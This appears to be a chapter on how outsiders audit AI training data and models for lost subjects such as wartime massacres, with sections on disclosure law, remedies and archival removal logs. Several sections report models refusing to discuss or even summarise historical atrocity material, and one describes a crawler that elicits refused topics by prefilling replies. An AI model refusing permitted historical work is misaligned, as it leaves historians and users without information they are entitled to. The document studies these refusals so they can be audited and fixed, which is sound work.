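A historian who suspects that a model's training data lost the record of a war usually can't see the pipeline's seeds, filters or logs. An outsider has at most a released dataset, a model, or a public statement by the developer.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it can't show by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Released dataset | Which subjects are missing, or rarer than in comparable text | Which step lost them |
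| Model | Which subjects it refuses and which it knows little about | Whether its training data lacked the subject |
| Public statement | That the developer used synthetic data or filters | Which subjects lost text, and how much |

### Searching an open dataset

The search starts with a list of people, events and terms that the dataset should mention. Encyclopedias are a convenient source, and archive catalogues add local events that encyclopedias omit.

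Making such a list takes a lot of manual work. Dai and colleagues took 401 topics from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, and added 20 that censors often target on the Chinese web. They used Wikipedia's search engine to find pages on each topic, but for "U.S. Global Image" it returned an article on image segmentation, a technique for dividing pictures into parts. They had to check the page titles by hand and reword the topics that had failed. Pew's topics also reflect American concerns, so a list for the soldier's war would need sources from the country where it took place, as well as older spellings and names in local languages.

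Several public tools can search large datasets. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built the first three in the table.

| Tool | What it searches | Main limit for finding gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Infini-gram | Exact word sequences in open corpora such as C4 and the Pile | A different spelling or capital letter makes a different sequence |
| Infini-gram mini | Exact strings in larger collections, including some raw Common Crawl text | It covers only the crawls its makers have indexed |
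| OLMoTrace | Passages in answers from the institute's OLMo models that match their training data word for word | It finds text that is present, so it can't list what is missing |
| Hugging Face's dataset viewer | Words in datasets that the site hosts | It indexes only the first part of very large datasets |

If a search finds nothing, the auditor should first try other spellings, then search for something harmless from the same source, such as a river or a railway station near the village. If the auditor can find the river but not the massacre, spelling is less likely to be the reason.

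A count of pages in a dataset means little without a comparison. Suppose the names of 100 massacres appear on 40,000 pages of a raw web crawl and on 3,200 pages of a dataset made from it. The names of 100 battles and treaties from the same wars also appear on 40,000 pages of the crawl, but on 8,000 in the dataset. The dataset kept 8% of the pages naming the massacres and 20% of those naming the battles and treaties, a ratio of 0.4. This ratio approximates relative retention, using the battles and treaties to represent everything else.

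The comparison works only if both counts come from the same crawl and treat duplicates the same way. If 50 websites copied one account of a massacre and the dataset's makers kept a single copy, the ratio would fall even without a safety filter. The auditor should count pages rather than mentions, because one long page can repeat a name hundreds of times. The auditor should also exclude Wikipedia. Developers often add it whole as a trusted source, so its article on a massacre can remain after a filter has removed every other account.

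Finding softened text requires a different search. If "killed", "shot" or "massacre" appears near the village's name on 70% of the crawl's pages that mention the village but only 30% of the dataset's, either a filter removed the more graphic pages or a generator reworded them. Comparing some of the remaining pages with their originals should show which.

### Telling refusal from ignorance

An auditor who has only a model must find out what it knows by asking. Web search has to be off, because otherwise the test measures what the model can look up. The auditor then asks about each event in three forms:

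- an open question in neutral words, such as "What happened at Adeko in March 1896?";
- a multiple-choice question about the same event;
- a request to summarise a short encyclopedia passage about it, which the auditor supplies.

A model needs no prior knowledge to summarise a passage, so a refusal to summarise one is hard to attribute to ignorance. Repeating the open question in other wordings and in the region's language helps, since a model may answer in one language and decline in another.

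A multiple-choice question lets a model show knowledge without writing about the subject. An auditor can score either the option letter the model rates most probable or the answer it writes. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, found that the two methods gave different answers for up to 66% of opinion-poll questions with Llama 2 7B, which also refused as many as half of them. On a general knowledge test, the same model refused every question about moral scenarios. An auditor who scored only its written answers would have given it zero on that subject and might have mistaken the refusals for ignorance. The models tested are old, but auditors should still check both kinds of result where the service provides probabilities.

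Lucky guesses also raise multiple-choice scores. If a model guesses evenly among four options whenever it doesn't know, the share it knows is

(score − 25%) ÷ 75%

A score of 40% therefore suggests that the model knows roughly 20% of the answers. Models can often rule out an option or exploit a pattern in the answers, so this estimate tends to be too high.

Finally, the auditor asks the same kinds of question about harmless events that are equally rare. One measure of rarity is the number of web pages that name the event, which the auditor should count in an unfiltered source. In a filtered corpus, a well-documented massacre may look obscure, and the auditor would then compare it with harmless events that really are obscure. The model would do badly on both, so the auditor would miss the gap.

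### A reference list of 200 events

Suppose an auditor lists 100 massacres and a total of 100 battles, treaties and elections of similar rarity. The table gives invented results, each out of 100, for four models. All four models answered every multiple-choice question.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Massacres: open question right | 32 | 30 | 35 | 12 |
| Massacres: open question refused | 60 | 2 | 1 | 58 |
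| Massacres: multiple choice right | 82 | 43 | 49 | 40 |
| Massacres: summary of a supplied passage refused | 45 | 1 | 0 | 44 |
| Harmless events: open question right | 80 | 78 | 36 | 79 |
| Harmless events: multiple choice right | 85 | 84 | 50 | 85 |

Model A has learned facts about the massacres but often refuses to discuss them. Its multiple-choice accuracy is almost as high on the massacres as on harmless events. When it answers open questions about them, 80% of its answers (32 of 40) are correct. It also refuses to summarise many of the supplied passages.

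Model B rarely refuses to answer, but it scores far lower on questions about the massacres than on those about the harmless events. Its multiple-choice scores, corrected for guessing, are about 24% on the massacres and 79% on the other events. Missing or distorted training text could explain this pattern, but so could a developer training the model to give false answers, so the auditor should check whether the wrong answers repeat a stock account.

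Model C scores poorly on rare events of all kinds, so its poor score on massacres is not evidence of a gap. The test can't rule out a small gap, though, because with 100 events in each group, the 95% interval for the difference on open questions runs from 14 points worse on massacres to 12 points better.

Model D both refuses and lacks knowledge. If its developer removed the refusals, users would mostly get wrong answers, since the model is right in only 12 of the 42 cases where it answers.

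Giving the same 200 questions to models from other developers can narrow the explanation. If they all answer well, the web evidently holds enough text about the massacres, and something in Model B's own training probably caused its gap. If they all answer poorly, little text may exist, or the developers may have used similar filters. Many model families are also trained on the same web crawls and on one another's output, so they are less independent than they look. For an open model, the best comparison is often its own base model. If the base model can answer questions that the assistant refuses, the developer's later training probably introduced the refusals.

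### Finding refused subjects without a list

A reference list reveals only refusals that someone thought to test. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) instead built a crawler that gets a model to name sensitive subjects, discards duplicates, tests whether the model refuses requests about each one, and uses the refused subjects to find more.

The test needs realistic requests, because when the crawler prompted the model only for its opinion of a subject, it missed refusals that depend on what a user wants, such as when someone asks about the model's personal preferences. Rager and colleagues therefore had the model write six requests about each subject. They counted the subject as refused if the model declined to write or answer at least half of them.

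They measured coverage on Tulu 3 8B, an open model whose published safety training covers 36 topics. According to the paper's abstract, the crawler found 31 of them within 1,000 prompts, but the paper's breakdown by category adds up to 30, or 83%. Asking the model for a list found 28 with fewer prompts. Both methods found every topic in the categories for harmful language, malicious uses, misinformation and privacy. Most of the topics they missed were personal requests, such as asking the model to share a dream.

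The crawler was more useful on a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1, where direct questions failed to reveal which political subjects the model refused. It found refusals on Taiwan, protests, human rights and sensitive historical events. This seems to conflict with Naseh and colleagues' finding that the smaller models DeepSeek trained on R1's output, apparently including this one, censored almost nothing. One possible reason for the difference is that the crawler also counts refusals to write requests, and a model might decline that task but still answer a historian's question.

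Perplexity, an AI search company, had retrained a model of the same size, R1-1776, to remove this censorship, and a fixed test had detected none. The crawler nonetheless found ten groups of politically sensitive subjects that R1-1776 refused to discuss. These refusals came from a compressed version, which stores weights at lower precision to save computing power. The full-precision version refused none of the ten. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that developers had evaluated the full-precision version, but the company's service ran the compressed one. Perplexity had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025.

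The case supports testing the version that people use more strongly than it supports preferring crawlers to fixed tests. The original test might have caught the same refusals if Perplexity had run it on the compressed model. A crawler can find subjects that nobody put on the test, but it has to supply the opening words of the model's reply. Anthropic's service allowed this at the time of the study, but OpenAI's, Google's and xAI's did not.

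### What the law makes developers publish

The European Union and California both require developers to publish summaries of their training data, but neither requires them to say which subjects their filters removed.

| | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|
| Who must publish | Providers of general-purpose AI models | Developers of generative AI systems open to Californians |
| Since when | 2 August 2025 for new models; older ones have until 2 August 2027 | 1 January 2026, for systems released since 2022 |
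| Synthetic data | Whether the developer used it, and which marketed models generated it | Whether the developer used it; the purpose is optional |
| Filtering | A general description of measures against illegal content | Whether the developer cleaned or changed the data, and why |
| Amount removed, by subject | Not required | Not required |

The EU requirement comes from the AI Act, and the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what the summary must contain. Developers must declare data they created to train a model directly on another model's output. The template excludes the use of AI to "clean or enrich data", such as by producing depth maps or descriptions of images. A memoir rewritten by a generator as a textbook section should count as synthetic data. A developer who used AI to soften the same memoir might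 call that cleaning, and the examples don't make clear whether the exclusion would apply.

The filtering section covers only content that is illegal under EU law, such as child sexual abuse material and terrorist content. It leaves out data selection, so a developer whose filter deletes lawful war testimony has nothing to report there. Another field is slightly more relevant because if a developer used only part of a large public dataset, the summary must indicate the general approach to choosing that part.

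The sizes that developers must report also don't show how much text they discarded. Developers give the amount of text after processing, and they choose from three ranges, the highest of which is "more than 10 trillion tokens". A developer that discarded 1 trillion tokens could report the same range as one that discarded 40 trillion.

The European AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a recent amendment postponed the Act's main requirements for high-risk systems but left this date unchanged. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent model providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August.

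OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) shows what an outsider can learn from a completed template. OpenAI names GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 among the generators of its synthetic data, along with unnamed internal and third-party models. It describes the text as "curated and filtered for quality and safety", but gives no amounts, thresholds or subjects. For the template's list of main web domains, OpenAI gives only kinds of site, such as patent repositories and legal resources.

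The names of the generators are the most useful part for an auditor, who can ask those models to write about the 200 events and count refusals. High refusal rates would show that the pipeline was at risk of leaving out the subject, but not that it did, because OpenAI may have used different settings internally or never asked the models to write about those events.

California's law, AB 2013, requires less detail about generators but covers more uses of data. The California Legislature (2024) defines training to include testing, validating and fine-tuning, so the law also covers synthetic test data. It defines synthetic data generation as using "seed data" to create artificial data with some of the seed data's statistical characteristics. The current text, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 3111*, requires developers to disclose whether they cleaned, processed or modified the datasets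 and for what purpose, but they can do so without saying what was lost.

In practice, the answers can be very short. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers synthetic data in one sentence, where the company states that it uses such data. In another sentence, OpenAI states that it processes its datasets to improve its models' "performance and accuracy", without mentioning safety filters. Anyone who read only the California page would miss the safety filtering that OpenAI declares in its EU summary.

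The California law also faces a lawsuit, which Elon Musk's company xAI filed in December 2025. xAI argues that datasets are valuable trade secrets because they aren't public, according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that a federal judge refused to block the law in March 2026 and that an appeals court heard the case on 18 November. The court had published no decision by 28 November, so developers must still comply.

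Both laws apply to developers of models or AI systems, so someone who publishes only a dataset seems to fall outside them.

### Why the cause usually stays hidden

A dataset with no pages about a massacre can look the same whether a filter removed them, a generator refused to rewrite them or nobody ever wrote any. Rager and colleagues point out that a model's refusal may come from deliberate training or from generalising too far, and that telling these apart requires access to the training data. The model may also have learned to refuse from generated text.

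The timing of a change is weak evidence of its cause. Dai and colleagues detected new GPT-5 refusals about medication abortion that began around the time Texas legislators passed a bill letting people sue anyone who mailed abortion drugs. OpenAI may have been reacting to the bill, but an unrelated update could have had the same effect. Timing is more persuasive when it matches something the developer has announced. OpenAI had said that GPT-5 would refuse less than earlier models, and the same monitoring found that it refused less often than GPT-4.1 on almost every topic.

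An outsider can get closer to the cause of a gap if the developer has released more than the finished product. Two versions of a dataset that differ in one step show what that step removed, as they did for C4's word list. If the developer has published the filter, the auditor can run it on pages that are in the raw crawl but missing from the dataset. If it rejects, say, 90% of the missing pages about massacres and 15% of those about battles, the filter probably explains much of the difference, although an earlier step may have removed some of the pages first.

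Without such releases, the remaining evidence is in the developer's records. Historians and independent auditors have no right to see those records, and they can't plant test documents in a private pipeline. The AI Office can demand documents and access to models. It could take the 100 massacres from the reference list and ask how many documents naming them entered and left each step of the pipeline, provided the developer kept count.

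## Deciding what to restore, what to leave out and what to record

In the worked example on wartime sexual violence, the pipeline lost 95 of 200 passages. Restoring all of them would bring the subject's relative retention back to about 1, but there may be good reasons to leave some out. The operator therefore has to read the lost passages before choosing a remedy.

### Dangers, mistakes and disagreements

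Some material is left out deliberately to protect against a stated danger. In 2022 Stability AI removed pornographic images from the training data of its image generator, Stable Diffusion. According to Fortune (2022), the company's founder, Emad Mostaque, told users that the company had to choose between stopping people from generating images of children and stopping them from generating pornographic ones, presumably because a model that can generate both can combine them. A reviewer who judged each image separately would miss this danger.

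Other losses are mistakes, in which a filter removes text that its own standard would keep. *SHELF* (2026) describes a synthetic corpus for testing how well models catalogue documents. The researchers checked it for documents that gave away their own labels. The first version of the check flagged 15% to 20% of the corpus, mostly wrongly, because it reacted to a label's words in ordinary sentences. Once they limited the check to text presented as a label, such as a heading, it flagged 2.48%. Safety filters make similar errors. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) reports that the list of adult websites used for the OSCAR web corpus included sites on LGBTQI+ topics.

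Informed people disagree about some of the losses. Stranisci and colleagues give the example of a sentence accusing the Democratic Party of using asylum to bring in voters. All three guard models flagged it, but an annotator objected that removing it would lose a political point of view. Another reader could reasonably remove it as slanted.

To sort the losses, two people can independently apply the written standard to each passage. A passage counts as contested if they still disagree after discussing it or if the standard doesn't cover it. The 95 lost passages might divide as follows.

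| Group | Passages | Decision | Relative retention afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated danger, such as naming living victims | 8 | Leave out | 0.54 |
| Mistake | 69 | Restore, and fix the cause | 0.90 |
| Contested | 18 | Keep the originals until named people decide | 0.99 if all return |

### Remedies and how they fail

The operator should rule out a technical fault first. One of the models used for *SHELF* returned its reasoning but no document in 14.6% of calls, mostly for short texts. The researchers removed the affected records and raised the limit on output length.

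Changing a filter's threshold takes little work if the pipeline stored the scores. Stability AI reported in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) that its adult-content filter had "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset". The company made the filter less aggressive and trained the model further. It says this improved images of people, though it gives no counts. In the invented batch of 1,000 war passages, moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 kept 76 more harmless passages but also let through 10 more harmful ones.

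Changing what the filter examines may work better. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a filter that judged adult pages only by their web addresses, using a list of 4.6 million domains and a score for suspicious words. The aim was to avoid removing legal and medical text and text from minorities. This approach can still fail, as OSCAR's list wrongly included some sites and apparently missed much of the adult content.

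Human reviewers working on one subject can restore text that no filter threshold can separate from abuse. If two people each spend five minutes on a passage, 95 passages take about 16 hours of work and 10,000 take nearly 1,700. Review fails when the reviewers share a blind spot or have no clear standard to apply.

When a generator refuses or softens a passage, the operator can use the original text instead. This preserves the wording and requires no generation, but the original may be in the wrong format, such as a memoir chapter where the dataset needs a textbook section. It may also contain insults or private names that a rewrite would have removed, and a later filter may delete it. In the worked example, the generator refused 60 passages and the guard model removes a quarter of the passages it receives, so sending the 60 originals through the guard model would recover only about 45.

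Retrying refused passages with a second generator keeps the format consistent and often works, but it adds cost, and the output needs the same safety checks. It also helps less if the two models refuse the same passages. Suppose each refuses 30% of passages on a subject. Both would refuse 9% of the passages if their refusals were independent, but 24% if the second refused 80% of what the first refused. The second generator's passages may also share a style that the rest of the corpus lacks, so the operator should have it write some passages on other subjects too.

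Adding a warning label to a text instead of removing it lets whoever trains on it decide how to use it. *propella-1* (2026) labels documents on 18 properties, including safety and personal data, so that users can build their own filters. Maini and colleagues put the warning in the text itself, inserting a special marker at random points in unsafe passages. During generation, their software dropped the half of the candidate continuations most likely to lead to that marker. After further training on harmless maths problems, a model trained on rewrites, refusals and moral lessons gave harmful answers 20.0% of the time, compared with about 8% when the markers were added. But if a classifier marked massacre testimony as unsafe, the same software might steer the model away from the subject.

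Another method keeps risky words in the text but doesn't train the model to predict them, as Rathi and Radford did with medical tokens. In *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) continued training a 1-billion-parameter model on about 4 billion tokens, roughly 5% of them from Reddit posts that a toxicity filter had rejected. Ordinary training on the posts made the model write significantly more toxic text. When they excluded the toxic tokens from the prediction task, the model recognised toxicity better than the ordinarily trained one did, without learning to write it.

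This method works better for abusive text than for testimony, because a history model has to be able to state that soldiers shot villagers. It could also work for private names. In a second test, models learned facts about invented entities and answered questions about them while avoiding their names.

The best remedy to try first depends on where the pipeline lost the text.

| Cause of the loss | Try first | If that fails |
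|---|---|---|
| Moderation software blocked the request | Change the setting, if the provider allows it | Use a second generator |
| The generator refused | Use a second generator | Use the original text |
| A filter deleted the text | Review the subject and narrow the rule | Keep the text with a label |
| A rewrite softened the text | Change the prompt | Use the original, with a warning if needed |
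| The originals no longer exist | Look for other sources | Give the surviving texts extra weight |

### How OpenAI reweighted the images for DALL·E 2

The best-documented use of extra weight is in OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, a 2022 account of its image generator. It describes how the company removed violent and sexual images from hundreds of millions of captioned pictures. OpenAI set its classifiers to catch nearly everything harmful, accepting many false positives. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of those images didn't violate OpenAI's policy.

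To test the filters, OpenAI trained two versions of an earlier model, GLIDE, one on filtered and one on unfiltered images. Given the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered version produced mostly men, and the filtered version produced almost only men. OpenAI suspected that the original dataset showed women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and that the filters' classifiers might also be biased.

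The company then counted words in the captions before and after filtering. The frequency of "woman" had fallen by 14% and that of "man" by 6%. To correct this, it trained another classifier to guess whether an image came from the filtered or the unfiltered dataset, and gave each remaining image the weight

P(unfiltered | image) ÷ P(filtered | image)

If the classifier gives an image an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered set, the image gets a weight of 0.8 ÷ 0.2, or 4, and counts as if it appeared four times.

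OpenAI kept this classifier weak so that it would learn broad categories of image instead of the filter's exact rule. A perfect classifier would correct nothing, because every remaining image passed the filter and would get the same weight.

The last column below divides the remaining frequency of "woman" by that of "man".

| | "Woman" | "Man" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| After filtering | −14% | −6% | 0.91 |
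| After reweighting | −1% | +1% | 0.98 |

OpenAI's post swaps the two words when it reports the corrected figures, but The Decoder's *OpenAI aims to make DALL-E safer but runs into unexpected side effects* gives them in the order used here. The weights came from the images alone, so the improvement in the captions is a fairly independent check. The check covers only a few words that OpenAI chose, and reweighting improved the figures for most but not all of them. OpenAI also reports that the reweighted model behaved much more like the unfiltered one on the biased prompts, but gives no figure.

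Reweighting could not bring back the removed images. If the filter had deleted most pictures of breastfeeding, giving more weight to pictures of women at desks would restore the share of women without teaching the model anything about breastfeeding. The method also did not address bias in the original dataset, because it was designed to match that dataset.

Heavy weights also risk making a model memorise training examples. OpenAI found that when its earlier models reproduced a training image, the dataset always contained near-duplicates of it. A large weight acts like duplication, though OpenAI doesn't report whether its weights caused any copying. In the worked example, each of the nine surviving testimonies would count almost nine times, so a model might memorise their wording, including any names.

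OpenAI later changed the filters themselves, loosening the broad ones for sexual and violent images and adding narrower ones for categories such as graphic sexualisation and hateful imagery. According to the *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), this enlarged the dataset and reduced the model's bias against images of women, although the card gives no measurements. People in images from an early version were mostly white, young and female, so fixing a filter's bias doesn't guarantee balanced output.

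### The case for leaving text out

OpenAI justified its strict filters by arguing that it could always train a model on more data later, but that making a model forget is much harder. This argument is especially strong for models whose weights anyone can download. Restoring forum posts can bring back abuse, as Wang and colleagues' ordinary training did, and restoring a memoir can expose the soldier's neighbours. Restoring technical papers could undo a filter that had kept hazardous biology out of a model.

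Operators can restore removed data later only if they keep the originals. The strictest filter can also make a model less safe. When Maini and colleagues trained a model on only the safest pages, it gave more harmful answers than their model trained on unfiltered data. For contested text, the cautious choice is usually to leave it out of training for now and keep the original under restricted access.

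Review can also harm the people who do it. Someone checking text a filter removed about wartime sexual violence may spend days reading about rape. The two annotators in the audit by Stranisci and colleagues were interns, and a senior researcher supervised them closely. OpenAI reduced its labellers' exposure by having them check images flagged by a classifier that was set to flag far too much, so most of what they saw was harmless. This helped them find false positives but not the harmful images the classifier had missed.

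An operator can start with passages that barely crossed the filter's threshold, show reviewers a short description of each passage first, and let them decline to read it. But borderline passages are not a random sample, so the operator can't use them to estimate how often the filter is wrong.

### How archives account for what they destroy

Archives routinely allow most records to be destroyed. MetaArchivist writes in *The Two Machines* that roughly 1% to 3% of US federal records are worth keeping permanently. Archivists and agencies agree on the retention rules, and software increasingly applies them. The US National Archives publishes some of these rules as a machine-readable table that lists how long to keep records and which event starts that period.

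The Rhode Island Secretary of State's *Records Destruction* sets out how the state's agencies may destroy records. An agency first looks up how long an approved schedule requires it to keep them. It then checks whether a lawsuit, investigation or request for access requires keeping them longer. If not, it fills in a form with the schedule number, the title of the record series, the dates it covers and its volume, and certifies that it has met the conditions. It may destroy the records only after the state archivist countersigns the form, which the agency keeps permanently as the legal replacement for the records.

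Records that are not on a retention schedule are treated as permanent until someone adds them to one. Most pipelines do the opposite and discard whatever fails a step, whether or not anyone approved a rule for discarding it.

Maryland State Archives' *Records Disposal* also requires a certificate showing when and how the agency destroyed the records and which schedule allowed it. According to guidance from Great Yarmouth Borough Council in England, one purpose of such records is to answer any suspicion that officials destroyed files to avoid disclosing them. The entry should identify the destroyed files but ordinarily contain no personal data.

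Digital systems can create such entries automatically. NHS guidance, *Management of records when the minimum retention period is reached*, describes a "metadata stub" that remains to show what the system destroyed. HL7, which publishes standards for health data, requires systems to record each time they destroy the content of a record entry. Public Record Office Victoria, an Australian state archive, adds that destroying a record in a document management system should include destroying all its versions. By the same rule, a pipeline that deletes a private passage should also delete any rewrites of it from the dataset.

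### A removal log on the archival model

An operator can write a schedule before the run. It should list each kind of text the pipeline may remove, the reason for removing it, who approved the rule and how long to keep the originals. If the pipeline loses a passage that no rule covers, the operator keeps the original until someone decides what to do with it. Refusals and blocked requests will often fall under this default, because the operator didn't write the rules behind them.

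The removal log then needs an entry for each lost item. The table fills in two invented ones.

| Field | Passage from the soldier's memoir | Page on making a nerve agent |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | M-0417, passage 12 | W-9031 |
| Source | Published memoir, 400 words | Web page, 900 words |
| Subject | War and massacre | Chemical weapons |
| Step and version | Moderation software, July settings | Guard model, version 3 |
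| Result | Violence rated high; blocks at medium | Weapons score 0.97; threshold 0.5 |
| Approved rule | None | Rule 4: practical weapons instructions |
| Description | Witness account of killings in a village | Practical instructions, no historical content |
| Group | Mistake | Stated danger |
| Decision | Restore the original | Leave out |
| Who decided, and when | Two named reviewers, 3 August | Named safety lead, 5 August |
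| Original text | Kept; open to project staff | Kept for 90 days; two people have access |
| Next review | When the settings change | In one year |

An auditor can see from the description of the nerve agent page what kind of document the pipeline removed. The description contains no ingredients, quantities or web address, so it doesn't help anyone make the weapon or find the page. Error messages and full prompts can repeat the dangerous text, so they belong in a restricted file under the same identifier.

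The log can also hold a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the text. Someone who already has a document can use the fingerprint to check whether the pipeline removed it. For text that is easy to guess, such as a phone number, the calculation should include a secret key. Otherwise, an outsider could try every number until one matched.

The public version should give only totals by subject, step and reason. It should combine very small totals, because a count of one under a village's name could reveal that a particular survivor's testimony is missing.

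Software can fill in most of the log's fields, and at 500 bytes per entry, a log of 100 million removed documents takes up only 50 gigabytes. Recording the reasons behind human decisions takes more work. Bell and Bunn (2022), in *Dark archives or a dark age for reasoning over archives?*, review proposals that archivists record their reasoning, their sources and who did the work, and mark uncertain conclusions with words such as "perhaps". For contested passages, the log should also include the losing argument, because a later reviewer may find it more convincing.

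### Whether archival methods scale to web data

In *Lessons from Archives*, Jo and Gebru propose that dataset makers adopt archives' institutional structures as well as their documentation practices. A mission statement would commit a dataset to certain subjects or groups, and full-time curators would apply the statement under a professional code of ethics. Communities would help choose and describe material about themselves, and institutions would share collections and costs.

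Their model for selection comes from the Hoover Archives in California. There, a committee sets the mission and a more detailed collection policy, curators judge whether a group of sources fits, and staff then process the material and may discard individual items.

Jo and Gebru apply these ideas to WebText, the dataset OpenAI used to train GPT-2. It held 8 million documents from pages linked on Reddit, whose American users were disproportionately young, male and urban. They draft a mission statement for WebText that names Reddit as the source and research as the purpose, and another for a companion dataset of language from people who rarely write online. The companion dataset's material would come from interviews and community archives.

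A curator can't read every document at this scale. One person working 1,800 hours a year, at one minute per document, would need about 74 years to read WebText and nearly 3,400 to read C4's 365 million documents. Archivists seldom appraise one page at a time. A curator could instead read 300 removed passages on each of 40 subjects in 200 hours and change the filtering rule wherever it fails.

A mission statement doesn't need to get longer as the dataset grows. If it commits the dataset to including "witness accounts of violence against civilians", a reviewer can also point to the omission of a massacre as a failure.

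Community participation is harder to extend to the web. Jo and Gebru describe Mukurtu, a platform where Indigenous communities upload material, flag what is sensitive and decide who may see it. Web crawl operators collect pages without asking permission, and often can't tell which community a page concerns. Consulting survivors' groups about the subject list and the contested passages is more realistic, but it doesn't give those groups control over their own material.

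Sharing the work of labelling and review may be the most useful idea for web data, since many developers filter the same Common Crawl pages and could split the cost. Jo and Gebru warn that library consortia have suffered from bureaucracy and unequal power among members, and that companies may refuse to share proprietary data. They also acknowledge that their proposals cost money, need testing at larger scale and give curators considerable power, which several layers of review would only partly spread. One curator's mistake in the shared labels would also reach every developer who used them, so the developers would need to share their removal logs too.
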